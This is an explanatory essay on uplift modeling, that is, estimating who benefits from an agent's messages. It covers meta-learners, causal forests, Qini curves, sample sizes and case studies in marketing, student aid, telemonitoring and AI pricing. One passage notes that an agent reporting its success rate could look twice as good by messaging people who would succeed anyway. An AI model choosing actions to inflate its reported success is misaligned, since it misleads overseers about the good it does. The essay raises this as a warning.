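An agent that knows its messages raise employment by 4 points on average still doesn't know whom to message. Uplift modeling estimates the effect for each kind of person. If x stands for what the agent knows about someone before it acts, such as their occupation and how often they log in, the uplift is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

or the average effect among people with those characteristics. Statisticians also call this the conditional average treatment effect.

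### Likely to succeed or likely to benefit

The log example has three groups of 1,000 job seekers. The message raises the share who find work from 20% to 35% in group A, leaves it at 70% in group B and lowers it from 30% to 27% in group C.

Suppose the agent can message 1,000 people. If it chooses the people most likely to find work, it will message group B, and 700 of them will find work, as they would have anyway. If it chooses the people with the highest uplift, it will message group A, where only 350 will find work, but that is 150 more than without the message. An agent that reports its success rate will therefore look twice as good if it messages group B. Even an agent with unlimited messages should leave out group C, because messaging all three groups adds only 120 jobs.

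Marketers had this problem long before language models. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* describes a method that Radcliffe and Surry began developing around 1996, when companies usually used "response" models to choose whom to write to. These models predict who will buy after getting a mailing, including people who would have bought without one. US Bank made money by mailing an offer to all its existing customers. When it mailed only the 30% that a response model ranked highest, it gained almost no extra sales. An uplift model picked a different 30%, who produced 90% of the extra sales that came from mailing everyone. At a mobile phone company, a campaign to keep customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%, but limiting it to 30% of customers brought the share below 8%. Radcliffe and Surry developed commercial software for uplift modeling, so these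 are probably some of their best cases.

Marketers often describe four types of customer. Persuadables buy only if they get the mailing, sure things buy either way, lost causes never buy, and sleeping dogs buy only if left alone. As with the overall effect of 4 points, we can't tell from group A's uplift of 15 points how many people of each type the group contains.

Knowing the groups does help an agent judge its past successes. With only the overall rates of 44% and 40%, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 4/44. That figure subtracts the jobs lost in group C from the jobs gained in group A. If we calculate the bound within each group and count a negative uplift as zero, it becomes

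[(0.15 + 0 + 0) / 3] / 0.44 = 0.05 / 0.44 = 5/44

so at least 5 of every 44 successes depended on the message. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) proves that the same information can't support a higher lower bound. The upper bound falls from 100% to about 70%, because at least 40% of group B must be people who find work either way. For a successful recipient known to be in group A, the lower bound is 15/35, or 43%. In group B it is zero.

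### Estimating uplift

A real agent has dozens of facts about each person but no labeled groups. The methods below, like those for logs, need overlap and either random assignment or a record of every confounder. The facts must also date from before the agent acted.

The simplest approach is to train one model to predict outcomes with the message and another to predict outcomes without it, then subtract. For someone in group A, the predictions would be 35% and 20%. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls this the T-learner, for "two". It works well when many people got the message and many didn't, and when outcomes follow very different patterns in the two cases.

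Its weakness is that neither model is trained to predict the difference. Radcliffe and Surry illustrated this with 64,000 invented records in which the outcome depended mostly on one characteristic, while the effect of the treatment depended only on another and ranged from about 3 to 8. Both models split people by the first characteristic and ignored the second, so subtracting their predictions gave only noise. Linear regressions that kept both characteristics did much better, so the choice of model matters too. A related method, the S-learner, trains a single model and treats the message as one more fact about the person. That model may ignore the message, which biases the estimated uplift toward zero.

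Another approach replaces each person's outcome with a number that equals the effect on average. The transformed outcome is

Z = Y × [ W/e − (1 − W)/(1 − e) ]

where W is 1 for people who got the message and 0 for the others, and e is the propensity. If a coin toss decides who gets the message, Z is +2 for people who got it and found work, −2 for people who found work without it, and 0 for everyone else. In group A, 17.5% of people have +2 and 10% have −2, so the average is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. Any ordinary prediction method can then learn to predict Z from the facts about each person.

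This is inverse propensity weighting applied to one person at a time, so it needs correct propensities and is noisy. In group B, Z averages zero, yet 70% of people have a Z of +2 or −2. Estimating group B's effect from Z would take more than three times as many people as comparing success rates with and without the message. *Some methods for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation in high-dimensions* (2017) compares averages instead for this reason. The transformed outcome also performed poorly in simulations by Künzel and colleagues.

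Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for cases where one group is much larger than the other, such as when an agent has messaged only a few hundred of many thousands of job seekers. It starts with the same two models as the T-learner and uses them to fill in each person's missing outcome. In group A, the predicted chance of finding work without a message is 20%. A messaged person who found work therefore has an estimated effect of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, and one who didn't has an estimated effect of 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. Since 35% of the messaged people in group A found work, the average is again 0.15. For people who got no message, the estimated effect is their predicted outcome with a message minus their actual outcome.

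The X-learner then trains one model on the estimated effects of people who got the message (τ̂₁) and another on those of people who didn't (τ̂₀), and combines them:

τ̂(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + [1 − g(x)] τ̂₁(x)

The weight g(x) is usually the propensity. If few people got messages, g(x) is small and the result depends mostly on τ̂₁, which uses the model trained on the larger group to predict the missing outcomes. Errors in predicting missing outcomes carry over into the final estimate. The X-learner was never the worst method in the simulations, but the S-learner usually did better when the true effect was zero.

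A causal tree looks for differences in the effect directly. It repeatedly splits people by their characteristics, choosing the splits that make the effects on the two sides as different as possible. Within each final group, it compares people who got the message with people who didn't. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) develops the causal forest, which averages many such trees, each built on a different random sample of the data.

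A search through many possible divisions tends to favor those that look good by luck, which is the winner's curse again. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) proposed "honest" trees, which use some people to choose the divisions and others to estimate the effects. This leaves fewer people for each job. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared forests with and without honesty on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honesty worked reasonably well when effects differed little or the differences were hard to detect. When the differences were larger, honest forests could need up to 27% more data to be as accurate as forests without honesty. The comparison measured the accuracy of estimates for individuals, so someone who needs a trustworthy margin of error may still want honesty.

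### Testing a ranking

Nobody can check a model's prediction that the message will raise a particular person's chances of finding work by 15 points, although a prediction that the person will find work can be checked three months later. An operator can still test whether the model ranks people in a useful order, using a new group of people who played no part in training it and sending the message to a random half of them.

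Suppose the test includes 3,000 people, the results match the true rates, and the model ranks group A first, B second and C last. In the top third, 175 of the 500 people who got a message find work, compared with 100 of the 500 who didn't. The difference is 15 percentage points, so messaging all 1,000 would add 150 jobs. The operator repeats this calculation for the top two thirds and for everyone, then plots the extra jobs against the share of people messaged. The result is the uplift curve, also known as the Qini curve.

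Choosing people at random would give a straight line from 0 to 120 extra jobs. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) defines the Qini coefficient as the area between the model's curve and that line. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is (75 + 150 + 135)/3 = 120 and the area under the line is 60, so the coefficient is 60.

| How the agent ranks people | Extra jobs, top third messaged | Extra jobs, top two thirds | Extra jobs, everyone | Qini coefficient |
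|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest uplift first (A, B, C) | 150 | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Most likely to find work with a message first (B, A, C) | 0 | 150 | 120 | 10 |
| Least likely to find work without a message first (A, C, B) | 150 | 120 | 120 | 50 |
| At random | 40 | 80 | 120 | 0 |

The coefficient depends only on the model's ranking, so doubling every predicted effect would leave it unchanged. An operator deciding where in the ranking to stop also needs to know whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model with a higher coefficient can still be the worse choice for a particular budget. Radcliffe and Surry show two curves that cross. When a company contacts 20% of its customers, the first model produces 450 extra sales and the second 380, but when it contacts more than 40%, the first produces fewer than the second. Values from different datasets are hard to compare because researchers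 scale the coefficient in different ways.

### How many people it takes

Each point on an uplift curve estimates an average effect, as *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) notes, so it is subject to the same chance errors. In the test above, the 95% interval for group A's effect runs from about 10 to 20 points. For group C it runs from about −9 to 3, so the operator can't tell whether the message harms anyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the operator would need about 7,100 people from group C, or more than 21,000 job seekers in all.

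With 300 people instead of 3,000, group B would look better than group A about one time in eight. This assumes that the operator already knows the groups. A model that has to find them among dozens of characteristics makes many more comparisons, any of which could be wrong by chance.

Radcliffe and Surry offer two rules of thumb from their own experience. The comparison group should be at least ten times as large as it would need to be for measuring the average effect alone, which would mean about 24,000 people for the job-search agent. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect multiplied by the number of people in each group should also be at least 500, so an effect of 4 percentage points would require 12,500 people with the message and 12,500 without. Rare outcomes need far larger groups because the effects are usually small too. If a mailing raises purchases from 1% to 1.1%, each group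 needs half a million people.

Few agents have helped that many people in a comparable way. An operator with less data can compare two or three groups chosen in advance, or combine a simple assumption with the data, as researchers did in a trial of reminders to students.

### Students and patients

In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 randomly chose which students got extra texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the results to study which students should get reminders if only half could. In 2017, reminding everyone raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points before rounding. Reminding a random half would produce half that gain.

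Choosing the half with the highest uplift, as estimated by a causal forest, would produce 68% of it (95% interval: 60% to 77%). Choosing the students least likely to file on their own, who might seem to need reminders most, would produce less than a third. These students may have been too far from filing for a text to make a difference. In the job-search example, the people least likely to succeed alone were the best ones to message, but only because the numbers were invented that way. An agent needs a comparison group to tell which pattern applies.

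A simpler model did at least as well as the forest, achieving about 75% of the gain (interval 67% to 84%). It predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder raised everyone's log-odds of filing (the logarithm of the odds) by the same amount. An increase that takes a 50% chance to 56% takes a 5% chance to only about 6%, so the model favored students whose chance of filing was near the middle. The forest exaggerated the differences between students, which were actually about 55% to 79% as large as it predicted, depending on the year and the data used.

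Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders put any students off filing. When messages cost almost nothing and harm no one, an agent should send them to everyone, since targeting half the students gives up at least a quarter of the benefit. For an agent that writes cheap messages, an uplift model is therefore mainly useful for finding people like those in group C, and finding them takes the most data.

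Targeting matters more when help is expensive. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (Kou, 2026) studied a national program in Singapore in which patients with high blood pressure measure it at home and care teams follow the readings. After six months, 74.2% of 7,278 participants had controlled blood pressure, compared with 69.0% of similar patients outside the program. An uplift model ranked patients it had not been trained on by predicted benefit. The difference in control rates was 19 points in the top tenth (interval from about 8 to 30), 12 points in the next 40% and close to zero in the 40% after that. In the bottom tenth it was −7 points, which could be due to chance.

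These patients weren't randomly assigned to the monitoring program. Kou matched participants with other patients on age, earlier blood pressure and other recorded facts, but people who join such a program may also take their pills more reliably. If this difference is larger among some kinds of patients, it will look like uplift, and a Qini curve calculated from the same matched data won't reveal the error.

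Kou compared five estimation methods, and their scores were too close to tell which was best. A simple rule based on blood pressure, time since diagnosis and similar facts scored higher than four of the five. Among patients who started with uncontrolled blood pressure, it scored higher than all five. A clinic could apply such a rule without running a model, and its staff could see why the rule selected a patient.

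### Language models as uplift models

Language models can use information that doesn't fit in a table, such as case notes or a product's description. *LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok et al., 2026) trained one to allocate discounts at iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company. The model reads a summary of a customer's past behavior and predicts the smallest discount that would lead them to order. In a one-month randomized test on customers who had stopped ordering, it raised the share who ordered by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6% compared with the company's previous system. On data from an earlier randomized trial, it did about as well as an uplift forest on two measures and worse on a third.

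Midavaine and colleagues trained the model on ordinary logs, assuming that the discount a customer used was the smallest one that would have worked. A customer who would have paid full price but used a 20% coupon is therefore counted as needing 20% off. They also assumed that a larger discount never makes an order less likely, so the model can't identify customers whom a promotion deters. The live test is still good evidence that the new system allocated discounts better than the old one, but it did not measure what the discounts achieved compared with offering none.

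Text can also reveal who got the intervention. If a job seeker's case notes include "thanked us for the message", a model trained on those notes may use the remark to predict who finds work. But no such remark exists yet when the agent is deciding whether to write to someone new, so the model can't use it then. Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, studied this problem at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where a product's title might gain the word "clearance" after a decision to discount it. They penalized their model during training when its internal representation of a product made it easy to tell whether the product had been discounted.

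In a pricing trial, the effect for the 30% of products that the model ranked highest exceeded the average effect by 0.258 on Feng and colleagues' measure with the penalty, and by 0.106 without it. In a separate one-week test, the complete pricing system sold 5.45% more units than the control, but Feng and colleagues say this test doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution. A simpler precaution for the operator of a job-search agent is to save a copy of the notes before deciding who gets a message and train the model only on that copy.

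### People who can be moved and people who benefit

An uplift model estimates how much an action changes one chosen outcome. JD.com trained its model on the next day's sales and iFood trained its model on orders, but neither measures whether customers were better off. A model trained on clicks or replies will find the people whose clicks or replies are easiest to change, who may not be the people the agent helps.

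Suppose the job-search message raises the reply rate by 10 points in group A, 40 in group B and 20 in group C. A model trained on replies will rank B first, C second and A last, so it will have a high Qini coefficient for replies. But its coefficient for jobs will be −50, much worse than choosing people at random. An operator who saw only the coefficient for replies would conclude that the agent had learned whom it helps.

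A mailing before a 2006 election in Michigan raises the same concern in politics. It listed the voting records of recipients and their neighbors, and promised an updated list after the election. It went to 38,218 registered voters chosen at random and raised turnout by 8.1 points. Künzel and colleagues estimated the uplift and concluded that a campaign with a limited number of mailings should send them to people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. They also found signs that the mailing made a small number of people less likely to vote, and some recipients complained to election officials. The model identified the people most responsive to social pressure, but it had no data on whether they were glad to have voted or upset that their neighbors could see their record.

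A defender of uplift modeling can reply that the problem is the choice of outcome. The same methods work for employment after a year, wages or controlled blood pressure, and can show that help was useless even when it drew replies. An operator can also estimate uplift in several outcomes at once, and stop messaging groups in which messages increase complaints or reduce employment.

This answer is right but incomplete, because better outcomes are usually harder to use. A job that lasts a year takes more than a year to observe, and by then the agent may be running on a different model. If the message raises the share of people who get such jobs by only 1 percentage point, Radcliffe and Surry's rule would require 50,000 people in each group. Some benefits, such as whether the job suits the person, may not appear in any record. An operator could use replies as a substitute if a trial had shown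 that the people whose replies increased most also gained most in employment, but that trial would have to measure employment too.

Even with the right outcome, a ranking by uplift treats every extra job as equally valuable. It would rank someone with savings and a 16-point uplift above someone facing eviction with a 15-point uplift. An operator can give some people's outcomes more weight, but the data can't determine how much. A low uplift also applies only to the message tested. The people in group C still need jobs, and Athey and colleagues suggest trying different messages on people for whom the current ones do little.
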